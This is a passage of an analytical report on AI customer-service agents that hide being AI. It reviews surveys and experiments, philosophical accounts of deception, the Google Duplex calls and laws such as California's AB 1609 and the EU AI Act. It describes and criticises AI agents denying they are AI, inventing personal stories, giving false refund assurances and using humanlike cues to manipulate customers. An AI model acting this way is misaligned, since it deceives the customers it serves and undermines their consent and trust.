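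Even a disclosure such as "I am an automated chatbot" can leave a customer with a false belief if staff may also read and answer the messages. A more accurate version would be "I'm an AI assistant, and a member of our team may read and answer your messages."

### What customers want to know, and what concealment can cost

Most customers want companies to disclose their use of AI. In Smart Communications' *How important is it for companies to disclose*, based on a 2026 survey, 82% of consumers called disclosure very or somewhat important, from 75% of Generation Z to 88% of baby boomers. In Twilio's *AI Alone Won’t Cut It*, 54% wanted to know when they were talking to an AI. Both companies sell software for communicating with customers. Differences between the questions probably account for some of the gap, since it is easy to agree that something is "somewhat important".

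Customers who aren't told they are talking to an AI may not realise it. In Twilio's (2025) survey of 4,800 consumers in 15 countries, more than 70% believed they could identify an AI agent, but 90% failed when tested. This is also a vendor's survey, and the result of such a test depends heavily on which examples the vendor chooses. Two-thirds of the people who talked to Sara without a disclosure recognised that they weren't talking to a human, but Sara was a much cruder chatbot.

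Four studies from 2023 examined how people react when they learn that a company conceals its use of AI. In the first, 155 people read about a company with a voice chatbot that nobody could distinguish from a person. Participants who read that the company would hide the use of a chatbot from customers rated the company as less ethical and less trustworthy than participants who read that it would tell them.

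A third group read nothing about whether the company would tell customers they were talking to a chatbot. This group trusted the company about as little as those who knew it would conceal the chatbot, and the difference was not statistically significant. People may have trusted the company more for being open, or they may assume that a company that says nothing about disclosure doesn't plan to disclose.

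In the second study, participants imagined working for such a company. Those whose manager expected them to hide the chatbot from customers considered the request unethical, trusted the company less and were more likely to say they would leave. This matters in hybrid services, where representatives may have to keep up the pretence themselves by continuing a conversation under the chatbot's name or a human name the chatbot used first.

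In the last two studies, people evaluated a job candidate who had previously worked for a company that either hid its use of a chatbot or disclosed it. They trusted the candidate less and were less likely to offer a job when the company had hidden it. In the fourth study, professional recruiters offered that candidate an average of 5,300 yuan a month, about 17% less than the 6,363 yuan offered to the candidate from the company that disclosed its chatbot.

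These penalties are probably larger than a real company or its staff would face. The researchers told participants directly about the concealment, and the recruiters had little other information about the candidates. A real recruiter would meet the candidate and would seldom know what a former employer's chatbot said to customers. But none of the participants had been deceived themselves. Someone who has spent twenty minutes confiding in "Maya" about a dispute might react more strongly than someone reading about a company's policy.

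### Why more sales don't show that customers benefit

In the example of 1,000 loan customers, the company makes 80 more sales by not telling them they are talking to a chatbot. Whether those 80 customers benefit depends on what would have happened to them otherwise.

On Luo and colleagues' interpretation, concealment may have helped some customers. If the chatbot was as competent as a good salesperson and customers rejected it out of prejudice, disclosure may have led some to miss a loan that suited them. Others may have renewed a loan they would have decided against on reflection, and disclosure would have given them a useful reason to pause. Purchases by both groups count as successes in a purchase rate.

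The chatbot's competence doesn't show that customers benefited either, because the researchers compared it with people whose job was to sell. A caller can be very good at persuading customers to borrow but bad at judging whether they should. To find out whether customers benefited, the company would have to check later whether they could afford the repayments, had turned down a cheaper loan or regretted borrowing.

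Hiding that an agent is an AI could sometimes leave customers better off in a narrow sense. A customer who thinks the AI is a person may accept a correct answer without waiting for a human representative to repeat it, but may also accept a wrong one. A company could not tell from sales and satisfaction scores which happened more often. It could find out by randomly choosing which customers to tell that they are talking to an AI, then comparing how many problems it solved, how many customers came back and how many acted on wrong answers.

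Even a good result on those measures would not account for customers' wish to know, and whether concealment wrongs them is a separate question from whether it costs them money. For sales, a company could test more directly whether the missing information mattered by telling customers after they had bought that they had been talking to an AI, and letting them cancel for free. If hardly anyone cancelled, the company could reasonably argue that the information had made little difference to them. If many did, it would know that some of its extra sales had depended on customers not knowing.

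## When a humanlike agent deceives

Customers may object that a company deceived them if it hid that its AI agent is software, even if this cost them no money. To deceive someone is to cause or sustain a false belief. A company can do this without making a false statement, just as a car dealer can deceive a buyer by painting over rust.

This definition doesn't require anyone to intend the false belief. Some philosophers think it should, but Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) disagree in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* They point to care homes that give baby dolls to people with dementia. Many of these people come to believe that the doll is a real baby and try to feed it, although the toy's makers didn't intend to create that belief.

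Intention is a particular difficulty with AI agents because a language model can write a sentence that nobody at the company planned. Suppose a customer asks whether the agent, Maya, is a real person and the model answers yes, although its instructions don't mention the subject. The customer ends up with the same false belief as if a manager had ordered the lie, though the lack of intention affects how much we should blame the company.

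The definition also does not settle whether a deception is wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey judge that by whether it is likely to harm individuals or society, whatever the motive. They accept that a robotic pet seal can comfort people even if some of them believe it has feelings.

### Five cases

| What the AI agent does | Possible false belief | Who intends it | What the customer may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
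| Denies being an AI | A person is answering | The company, if it wrote the instruction; otherwise possibly nobody | The chance to ask for a human representative |
| Stays silent when the customer assumes it is a person | A person is answering | Possibly nobody at first; the company, if it knows and lets this continue | Privacy, and effort spent sparing someone's feelings |
| Uses a human name and breathing sounds | A person is speaking | The company or its voice supplier, if they want the voice to pass as human | The chance to decide how far to trust the voice |
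| Invents a personal history | The speaker has had the same problem | The company, if it wrote the story; otherwise possibly nobody | Good judgment about the advice, and confidences offered in return |
| Says "I'm sorry" after disclosure | The software feels regret, or someone will now act | Usually nobody | Usually nothing; sometimes a complaint dropped too soon |

An agent's denial that it is an AI is the hardest of these deceptions to excuse. The customer has shown that the answer matters to them by asking, and a truthful answer would take a few words.

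Silence is more complicated because a company can't correct a belief it doesn't know about. But if a customer writes, "Thanks Maya, I hope they let you go home soon," the customer clearly thinks Maya is a person, and replying "Thank you, so do I!" would reinforce the mistake. The company is also partly responsible for unspoken mistakes that its design encourages. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* that developers make some of these design choices unconsciously.

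A name alone is weak evidence of a person, since most people know that Siri is software. Sounds are harder to judge, but a useful test is whether the sound would still serve its purpose for a customer who knew the truth. An "um" can show that the agent is still working on an answer, even to someone who knows it is a machine. Humanlike speech remained effective with YunYou's truck drivers after disclosure. A breathing sound may make speech more pleasant, but it is also a false clue about the speaker, because software doesn't need to breathe. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, notes that companies engineer synthetic voices to sound human. A company that wants the sound only for comfort should be willing to keep it after a clear disclosure.

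Disclosing that Maya is an AI also makes a claim to have a nephew hard to believe. It gives less protection against a claim such as "I've helped hundreds of people with this, and most chose the express plan." Software could have helped that many people, so a customer who knows Maya is an AI may still believe the claim even if the model made it up.

Few people think an AI agent that says "I'm sorry" feels sorry, but customers may think someone has accepted responsibility or will look into the problem. In the Alibaba refund case, the agent's claim that there was no issue could have cost the customer money even if the agent had not apologized.

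### The Google Duplex calls

Google's Duplex, a system that makes bookings by phone, used humanlike sounds and did not disclose that it was software. In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of it calling a hair salon and a restaurant. According to Fortune (2018), the people who answered apparently had no idea that they were talking to a robot. Quartz transcribed some of what they heard, including "Do you have anything between 10am and, uh, 12pm?" Here the software acted for a customer and misled staff, which reverses the usual roles in customer service.

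The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and said the fillers were there to deceive. Google's Leviathan and Matias (2018), by contrast, describe in *Google Duplex* how frustrating it is to talk to stilted computerised voices. In Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*, Google's Scott Huffman says the fillers made conversations more natural and denies that the company was trying to impersonate people.

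Huffman may be right about Google's aims, but Duplex could still have deceived people. Google could have foreseen that people would mistake a natural voice for a person's if it didn't identify itself as software. The NZ Herald reported that Google's engineers had said they wanted to be "clear about the intent of the call", but a caller can state its purpose, such as booking a haircut, without disclosing that it is software.

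Within days, Google promised to build in disclosure. In later tests, according to Scientific American, Duplex introduced itself as the Google Assistant and said that the call was automated and would be recorded, but it could still say "um". Google had kept the fillers while correcting the false belief that the caller was human. This supports its explanation that it needed the fillers, but also shows that they did not require concealment.

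Even the new introduction could become misleading. Huffman said that Duplex completed about four in five calls without help, and that human operators could take over when it failed. Restaurant staff who had just heard the call was automated might then be talking to a person.

The salon probably lost a few minutes and the chance to refuse an automated call. Tools that let anyone place such calls could do more damage. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, warns that people can have OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, phone others and pretend to be human. Marcus describes a possible use, not a particular call. But a user who told the agent to pretend would clearly intend to deceive, whereas intention is the main doubt in Google's case.

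### What the false belief is about

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defines deception by robots more narrowly. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some ulterior purpose of the robot's or of someone else's. Danaher then distinguishes three kinds of deception by their subject:

- **External state deception** concerns the outside world. An AI agent might tell a customer that a parcel has left the depot when it hasn't.
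- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the machine has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. "I feel awful about your parcel" would be an example if the software feels nothing.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the machine does have. An AI agent might chat casually while scoring how likely the customer is to accept a smaller refund.

Danaher judges external state deception by the same standards he applies to people. If a human representative shouldn't invent a delivery date, neither should an AI agent.

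Danaher claims that superficial state deception usually isn't deception, based on a view called ethical behaviourism. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge whether a friend cares about us by what the friend does. Danaher argues that we should judge machines the same way, and that being made of metal or lacking a brain doesn't outweigh consistent behaviour. The argument is about what counts as evidence of caring, and it leaves open whether caring is more than behaviour.

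Sharkey and Sharkey's account conflicts with Danaher's argument, though they don't discuss it. They hold that robots have no feelings, now or in the foreseeable future, so a person who believes that a robot cares about them is mistaken. Since the robot's appearance and behaviour caused that belief, the robot has deceived them.

The two accounts differ on how much we can infer from behaviour. For today's AI agents, sympathetic wording is poor evidence of an inner state because a company can change it with a few instructions. In the Agnes AI experiment, the model's warmth depended on which instructions it had received.

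Danaher has a partial answer, because ethical behaviourism requires behaviour to be consistent and reasonably complete. A robot that expresses affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. By this standard, an AI agent that says "I really care about getting this sorted" and then closes the case unsolved gives the customer good reason to doubt it. Ethical behaviourism also would not excuse an agent that denies being an AI or invents a nephew, since there is plenty of evidence that both claims are false. In practice, the theory therefore gives companies much less of a defence than it first seems to.

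Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and compares it to betrayal. The comparison relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thick" relations, such as friendship, and "thin" ones, such as a sale. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty, which a friend betrays by secretly working against you. Most customer service is a thin relation, so "betrayal" is usually too strong a word for deception there. The word fits better if a company designs its agent to act like a customer's friend. Danaher also notes that some professional relationships, such as that between lawyer and client, carry duties of loyalty without friendship. An AI agent that gives financial advice comes closer to such a relationship than one that tracks parcels.

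### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Hidden state deception overlaps with dishonest anthropomorphism, a concept that Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger develop in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019). They built on an article by Margot Kaminski and colleagues about robots' eyes. When a person looks away, we assume that they have stopped watching. But a robot can turn its eyes away and keep recording with a camera somewhere else, so the human cue gives people a false sense of privacy.

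A chatty customer-service agent can have the same effect. People expect a human representative to forget most of a conversation, and they may talk to Maya as if she will too. But the company may keep every word, search the conversation for signs of frustration and use it to decide what to offer next time. A notice that Maya is an AI might not correct this belief, because customers can't learn from it what the software does with the conversation.

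Danaher points out that the term "deception" can conflate two complaints. One is that a machine lacks what its human features suggest, and the other is that it has abilities those features hide. A company could address either one alone, by removing the sympathetic wording while still recording everything, or by keeping the wording but no longer recording.

### Dennett and counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to any machine that passes as a person. In a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he compared such machines to counterfeit money and called for laws against making or passing on "counterfeit people". He feared that people would stop trusting one another, and that companies and governments would use these systems to control what people pay attention to and believe.

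The comparison with money applies well to an agent that claims to be human but poorly to one that clearly identifies itself as AI, since a banknote marked "specimen" doesn't weaken confidence in the currency. Dennett's own remedy included a kind of digital watermark, with severe penalties for removing it. That would require disclosure but still allow labelled AI agents.

Some critics accused Dennett of inconsistency. He had long argued that we can reasonably treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it will do. If that works for a chatbot, the critics asked, what makes the chatbot counterfeit? Danaher rejects this criticism in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* (Philosophical Disquisitions), partly because a system can have beliefs and desires without being a person. We might say that a chess program wants to protect its queen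 without calling the program a person.

Danaher raises a different doubt, that many kinds of AI could threaten people's freedom without seeming human. A recommendation system with no name or voice can still steer what people buy. This weakens the case for a ban on humanlike systems, but it doesn't excuse an agent that lies about what it is.

Marcus wants to revive Dennett's proposal and also stop chatbots from using the first person. A first-person ban looks excessive for customer service. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, answers that began with "I" were no more convincing overall than those that began with "the system", and a ban would prohibit useful sentences such as "I can refund the delivery charge."

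### The case against concealment

One argument is that concealment undermines consent. A customer who agrees to discuss a debt with Maya may be agreeing to discuss it with a person, and might not agree to discuss it with software. The argument is stronger when the truth would change the customer's decision, as it did for many borrowers in the loan experiment. A company that withholds the information because so many customers would act on it can't reasonably call it trivial.

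Even if some of those borrowers were prejudiced against a competent machine, people are free to refuse an unexpected sales call for almost any reason, including a bad one. The company could try to persuade them that the chatbot is good at its job.

Concealment also interferes with customers' autonomy, their ability to run their own affairs based on what is true. Beyond deciding whether to take part, a customer who knows that Maya is software can choose to skip the pleasantries, ask for a human representative or check an unusual answer. Autonomy doesn't require a company to reveal everything, and few people need to know which program calculates their postage. But who or what is answering affects how people conduct the whole conversation, so it deserves more weight than most technical details.

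Another objection is that humanlike agents can manipulate people by using their social feelings to get around their judgment. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, warns that businesses can use counterfeit people, including humanlike voices on the phone, to do this. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a machine's signals really serve. The company and the customer largely want the same thing when a parcel is late, but not when the customer is trying to cancel a subscription. If the agent then says "I'd be so sad to see you go", it gives the customer a reason to stay that has nothing to do with the subscription, whereas a discount would be a relevant reason.

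The evidence doesn't show that every humanlike cue manipulates people. The clothing retailer's chatbot made customers more willing to accept good offers but no more willing to accept poor ones. Companies still have an incentive to test what benefits them. Ferrario and colleagues observe that companies can gain engagement and customer retention from humanlike design while users and institutions bear the harm.

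Finally, concealment may damage trust in real people. If some Mayas are human and others are software, a human representative may have to prove that she is human before a customer takes her sympathy seriously. There is a little evidence of this suspicion in Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, where customers whose chatbot had failed suspected that a very quick human reply came from a bot. Nobody had lied to these customers about the chatbot, so labelling the software may not be enough. Companies may also need to tell customers when a person has joined.

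### The defences

Companies can point out that much courtesy is conventional. Nobody thinks a letter signed "yours faithfully" promises loyalty. A defence of this kind of pretence in Gizmodo gives the example of someone who shows an interest in a colleague's sports team without caring about the team. On this view, the interest shown in the colleague is what matters.

This is a good defence of "sorry for the delay", which most customers will understand as manners. It doesn't cover "I'm a real person" or "that happened to my nephew", because there is no convention of disregarding such statements. Also, the colleague in the sports example may be pretending to care about the team but can still have a real interest in the other person, which an AI agent may lack.

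Another defence is that human representatives follow scripts too. They may read "I completely understand" from a card and feel nothing, or give customers a false first name. If that is acceptable, the same expression of sympathy seems acceptable from software. But the representatives' customers correctly believe that they are dealing with a person, who may notice something the script leaves out or be able to depart from it. So the comparison supports scripted courtesy from an AI agent, but not hiding that it is an AI. It is also a poor excuse for invented stories, which would be dishonest from a human representative too.

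Even if customers prefer a friendly agent, that doesn't mean they want to hold false beliefs about it. Xiao and colleagues argue that research has focused too much on the risks of humanlike design, and that designers should adjust it to support users' goals. This is reasonable where warmth helps, though sympathetic wording also annoyed many customers after a service failure. Xiao and colleagues also recommend balancing humanlike language with clear signals that the system isn't human.

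The most interesting defence is that disclosure can itself mislead. In Luo and colleagues' study, borrowers thought the chatbot less knowledgeable when it disclosed that it was a chatbot, although it was equally capable either way. The disclosure was true but caused a false belief, so it counts as deception on the broad definition.

The broad definition alone therefore can't determine which deceptions a company should avoid. Danaher's definition would not count the disclosure as deception, because a plain statement that the caller is an AI violates no normal expectation of honesty and serves no ulterior purpose. Sharkey and Sharkey would instead ask whether the false belief did harm, which it might if it led a customer to turn down correct advice. Hiding the AI would replace that belief with another false one, but the company can correct it by saying more, for example "I'm an AI assistant,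 and I can approve refunds of up to £50."

### Whether disclosure is enough

People can keep responding socially to an AI agent after being told it is an AI, as the truck drivers did. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, 67% of participants in one study attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. In another survey, people who read ChatGPT transcripts became more inclined to see it as humanlike, even though the researchers had told them a language model wrote the text. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes Dennett's view that the urge to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person is almost irresistible.

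But people can respond socially to a machine without holding a false belief about it, just as they cry at films without thinking that the actor has died. Danaher describes an argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions directly, without persuading people that the machine has feelings. If so, a company has not deceived a customer who merely thanks Maya out of habit, though it could still exploit the habit.

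In *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Selinger doubts that people can consent to humanlike AI as easily as they consent to fiction. Selinger points out that a film has clear boundaries, usually tells everyone the same story and comes to an end. A chatbot adapts to what each person tells it and can continue indefinitely, and its owner's motives may be hard to see. These differences are large for a companion app and smaller for an agent that finds a parcel and closes the case, although that agent also adapts to the customer and may serve motives the customer can't see.

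Selinger would therefore limit AI systems to the human features they need to do their jobs, and make developers justify any others. This suits customer service well, because a retailer would have to explain how a breathing sound or a made-up hometown helps the customer. Selinger also wants bots, when appropriate, to object if users treat them as conscious. Customers asking about a parcel could quickly find such objections tiresome. A bot needn't object when someone types "thanks, you're an angel", but it should answer directly and honestly when someone asks whether Maya will get into trouble over a complaint.

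Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that constant reminders would stop people from becoming attached to a robot. They would rather have manufacturers show in advance that sensitive products, such as those for young children or vulnerable older people, do no psychological harm. Requiring such evidence for every parcel-tracking agent would be disproportionate, but it makes more sense for an agent that talks to distressed fraud victims, who may struggle to question what a sympathetic voice tells them.

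A company could also find out which false beliefs remain after disclosure by asking a sample of customers, at the end of a chat, whether they think a person read their messages, whether they expect anyone to follow up and what they think the company will keep. If many expected Maya to call the depot in the morning, and nobody was going to, the company would know that saying "I'm an AI assistant" had not been enough to prevent that belief.

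## What laws and developers' rules require

Most laws on AI customer-service agents address only the false belief that the customer is talking to a person. They seldom restrict names, natural voices or sympathetic wording as such. Some newer laws also give customers a right to reach a human representative, which can matter even to a customer who knows the agent is software.

### California's AB 1609

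California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It protects people whose account address is in California, so an Ohio retailer of that size must comply when it serves them.

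The Act bans these businesses from representing that a customer service chatbot is human. The ban does not require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer believed the claim. A company will therefore find it hard to excuse a false claim by saying that nobody planned it.

A business must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled" into thinking it is human. This objective test depends on what an ordinary, sensible customer would probably conclude from the whole conversation, not on the company's intent or the belief of one unusually trusting customer. A fluent voice agent with a first name would almost certainly need a disclosure, while a crude menu bot that answers "Option not recognised" probably would not.

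The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous" and in the medium the chatbot uses, so a notice on a website doesn't cover a phone call, and a label in a chat window doesn't cover text messages. The Act doesn't specify when the company must make the disclosure or require the company to repeat it.

CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the identity rules first applied to anyone operating a customer service chatbot available to people in California. Lawmakers later limited the rules to large businesses, so a small online shop can call its chatbot human without breaking this particular law. They also dropped a plan to let the Attorney General write detailed regulations. Courts will probably have to decide what "likely to be misled" means.

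### Fifteen minutes or an appointment

AB 1609 also requires a covered company to give customers a simple way to ask for a human representative during its regular business hours, such as a menu choice or a spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day, so a customer who asks on Friday afternoon could lawfully get a call on Monday.

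Once a customer has reached a representative, the company must try to keep each hold to at most 15 minutes and total waiting time to at most an hour. Pharmacies that must offer patients a consultation may instead return a call within one business hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a company that has no phone line when the law takes effect doesn't have to open one.

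A business satisfies the "good faith" requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a 25-minute wait on a busy day is not necessarily a violation. This allowance applies only to the rules on reaching a person, so a company can't use it to defend a chatbot that claims to be human.

The Act doesn't require that the representative be able to solve the problem. A company could meet the deadline by connecting a customer in four minutes to someone with no authority to refund the delivery charge.

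Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so customers can't sue under it. A company faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for its first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. Those sums are trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million unless each conversation counts as a separate violation, which the text doesn't specify. If each one does, a thousand unlawful calls could cost nearly $10 million.

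Several exemptions narrow the Act:

- Telephone and water services that comply with certain rules of the state's utilities commission
- Hospitals, for communications about care, appointments, billing and related matters
- Consumer reporting agencies, such as credit bureaus
- Lines meant only for employees or for dealings between businesses
- Failures caused by emergencies, outages or other events beyond the company's reasonable control

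The definition of "services" also excludes those that offer a free option, so it will not cover many people's exchanges with the support bot of a free app.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) reports a union coalition's argument that chatbots get stuck in loops, repeat boilerplate and keep people away from work for hours. A customer who can't reach a pharmacist may face consequences worse than frustration. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, made similar arguments about housing, utilities and travel.

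The unions also objected to companies replacing human representatives with chatbots. They have an interest in those jobs, but the survey by Kagan and colleagues supports their complaint about service, since chatbots resolved far fewer requests than people did.

The committee also cites weaker evidence, a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. The executive who wrote about the survey works for the company that conducted it, and a minute is a short wait. The committee summarized generative AI chatbots by saying "everybody hates them", which considerably overstates the research on satisfaction.

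Business groups mostly objected to the deadlines and the cost. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "significantly onerous" in a letter about the June version and warned that they could raise prices and lower service quality. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) had earlier criticised a five-minute limit as too rigid. Lawmakers raised that limit to 15 minutes and added the appointment option, which resolved much of this complaint in the final Act.

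InternetWorks, an industry group quoted by the Senate committee, argued that time limits would push representatives to work fast instead of solving the problem. This objection is serious because, although AB 1609 limits waiting and not the length of the conversation, a manager with a full queue can shorten the waits by hurrying representatives.

InternetWorks also feared that adding even a small AI chatbot would trigger expensive duties, and that companies would use static help pages instead. In the final text, the duty to let customers reach a person also covers ordinary telephone service without a chatbot, so a company gains little by removing the AI from a phone line. It could still gain by steering people towards email or web forms, where the 15-minute limit doesn't apply.

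As late as August, the Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) opposed applying the bill to services that businesses sell to each other. The enacted text excludes channels intended solely for communication between businesses and defines a customer as a natural person, which addresses most of that objection.

It is hard to predict whether the Act will make companies use fewer AI agents. People avoid chatbots partly because they fear a second wait for a person, so more of them may try a chatbot first if they come to trust that this wait will be short. Suppliers are already adjusting. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes.

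California had already tried a narrower version of this right. According to Restaurant Dive, a state law lets food delivery platforms use automated support but requires them to promptly connect customers to a person if automation can't address the problem. Under AB 1609, customers only have to ask for a person, whether or not the chatbot has failed to help them.

### From intent to appearance

California's earlier bot law, SB 1001 of 2018, is much harder to break. It applies to someone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. A prosecutor must show that the user intended to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The user must also have aimed to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote.

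A retailer whose chatbot poses as a person to calm someone down about a late parcel may fall outside SB 1001, even if a manager ordered the pretence, because nobody is trying to sell anything. A retailer that gave its sales bot a human name because customers liked it could argue that it never meant to mislead them, and that defence would be relevant under SB 1001. Under AB 1609, the main question is how the bot would seem to a reasonable person.

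SB 1001 defines a bot as an "automated online account" where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. A voice agent on an ordinary phone line may not fit this definition. A hybrid like Lisa, the telecommunications chatbot, might not fit it either, since human representatives stepped in during most of its chats.

Other jurisdictions have chosen different triggers for disclosure.

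Unlike California's law, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act makes disclosure the default. From 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The article also requires the information to be clear and given no later than the first interaction.

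The difference between Europe's "unless obvious" and California's "likely to be misled" matters when customers are unsure whether they are talking to a person. More than a quarter of the participants who saw no disclosure mistook Sara, the food delivery chatbot, for a human. A company in California might argue that it had no duty to disclose because most reasonable people were not misled, but a company in Europe would struggle to argue that Sara was obviously a chatbot when so many people got it wrong.

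The European duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that rents a ready-made agent from a supplier may not be the provider. AB 1609 instead puts the duty on the business that serves the customer. The European penalties are far larger, at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a large company, whichever is higher.

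Maine's 2025 law resembles California's but has no revenue threshold. It bars businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless they give clear and conspicuous notice. "May mislead" is on its face a lower standard than "likely to be misled", though a court could treat the two much alike. A violation is also an unfair trade practice under the state's general consumer law.

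Under Utah's 2025 amendments, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction generally has to disclose it only when a customer clearly and unambiguously asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it unprompted in certain high-risk conversations, such as those involving sensitive personal data and significant financial or medical advice. A business has a safe harbour from enforcement of these disclosure rules if its AI agent identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation.

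Utah's approach doesn't interrupt customers who already know or don't care, but someone who firmly believes Maya is a person has no reason to ask. California's AB 410, a 2025 bill, would have required bots to identify themselves before an interaction and to answer truthfully when questioned. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill stalled in another committee.

AB 1609 imposes no separate duty to answer a customer who asks whether an agent is human. An agent that replies "yes, I'm human" breaks the ban on misrepresentation. Replying "I'm here to help with your order" makes no false claim, but the evasion could make a reasonable person more likely to be misled, in which case the law would require a clear disclosure.

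### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service, which are not yet law. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, the draft would make it a deceptive practice to use such a system without clearly telling customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative. Because the draft covers phone menus as well as AI chatbots, this requirement wouldn't depend, as AB 1609's does, on whether anyone was likely to mistake the system for a person.

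*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that city officials called the proposal the first of its kind in the country. That overstates its novelty, since California had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier. But unlike California's Act, the city's draft regulates the quality of automated answers. A business that promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to irrelevant menus, or gave them wrong information, would break the rules.

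The commissioner, Samuel Levine, argued that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and block refunds. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, Brinsa (2026) notes that the city also relies on a survey of chatbot users that Gartner published in 2023. Only 17% of their billing disputes were resolved, against 58% of their returns and cancellations. The survey predates much of the recent improvement in AI agents, so the rates may well be higher now, but the gap between the two kinds of request is a good reason to care about escalation.

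Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that businesses would have to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot couldn't help. Brinsa describes a looser mechanism, in which the city would presume that a business was breaking the rules if it offered no way to reach a person, and the business could try to rebut this. Customers would usually take a single step, such as pressing 0, to join a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody was free or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a message with a stated time for a reply.

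Businesses would have to pay restitution to customers they harmed, as well as fines of $525 for a first violation and up to $3,500 for repeated ones. They would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including the number of automated conversations that resolved the problem without a transfer and the number involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure can help show whether the problems counted in the first were really resolved.

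Under the draft, using a technology would also be no defence to breaking any rule the department enforces. A company would still be responsible for a false refund promise written by a model.

Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer quoted in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026), expects rules like these to make automation save less money but not to end it. That seems the most likely result, because a company would still save money whenever its agent found a parcel correctly, but would lose some of the savings it had made by leaving customers stuck in a loop.

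### What AI developers require

Companies that build customer-service agents on someone else's model must also follow the developer's rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, lets businesses give Claude another name and personality. A retailer can call it Maya, for example, and tell it not to discuss which model it runs on. But Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a human, and businesses can't turn this protection off.

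The word "sincerely" allows for fiction. A user who asks Claude to play a human detective, and then asks the detective whether he is human, is probably continuing the game. A customer with a complaint who types "is this a real person?" is asking sincerely. The constitution also directs Claude to tell customers what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

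The constitution sets aims for training, which a model can fail to meet. Anthropic's usage policy also requires companies to tell users of customer-facing chatbots that they are dealing with an AI.

In August 2025, OpenAI said its terms for voice models required developers to make clear to users that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious from context. The European test is similar. If a customer sincerely asks whether they are talking to AI, it wasn't obvious to them, and the business should already have made it clearer. Under these policies, customers can complain only to the business or the model's developer. But the model's developer can cut off a company's access to the model, which may worry a small company more than a $5,000 penalty.

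### A voice agent called Emma

Suppose a retailer large enough to fall under AB 1609 uses a voice agent that answers calls with "Hi, I'm Emma, an AI assistant. How can I help?" A customer calls about a late parcel. Emma says "um" while it searches the records, and a few minutes later it says, "I understand how you feel." It doesn't mention being an AI again.

| Rule | Name and "um" | One disclosure at the start | "I understand how you feel" | Customer asks for a person |
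|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609 | Allowed, but make disclosure necessary | Probably enough if clear | Not covered | 15 minutes or an appointment |
| SB 1001 | Matter only as evidence of intent to deceive | Protects the company if clear | Not covered | No right |
| EU Article 50(1) | Allowed, but make the AI less obvious | Enough if clear | Not covered | No right |
| Maine | Allowed with notice | Probably enough if clear | Not covered | No right |
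| Utah | Allowed | Emma must still answer if asked; safe harbour needs more | Not covered | No right |
| New York City (proposed) | Allowed | Enough if clear | Not covered | One step to a queue, or an alternative |
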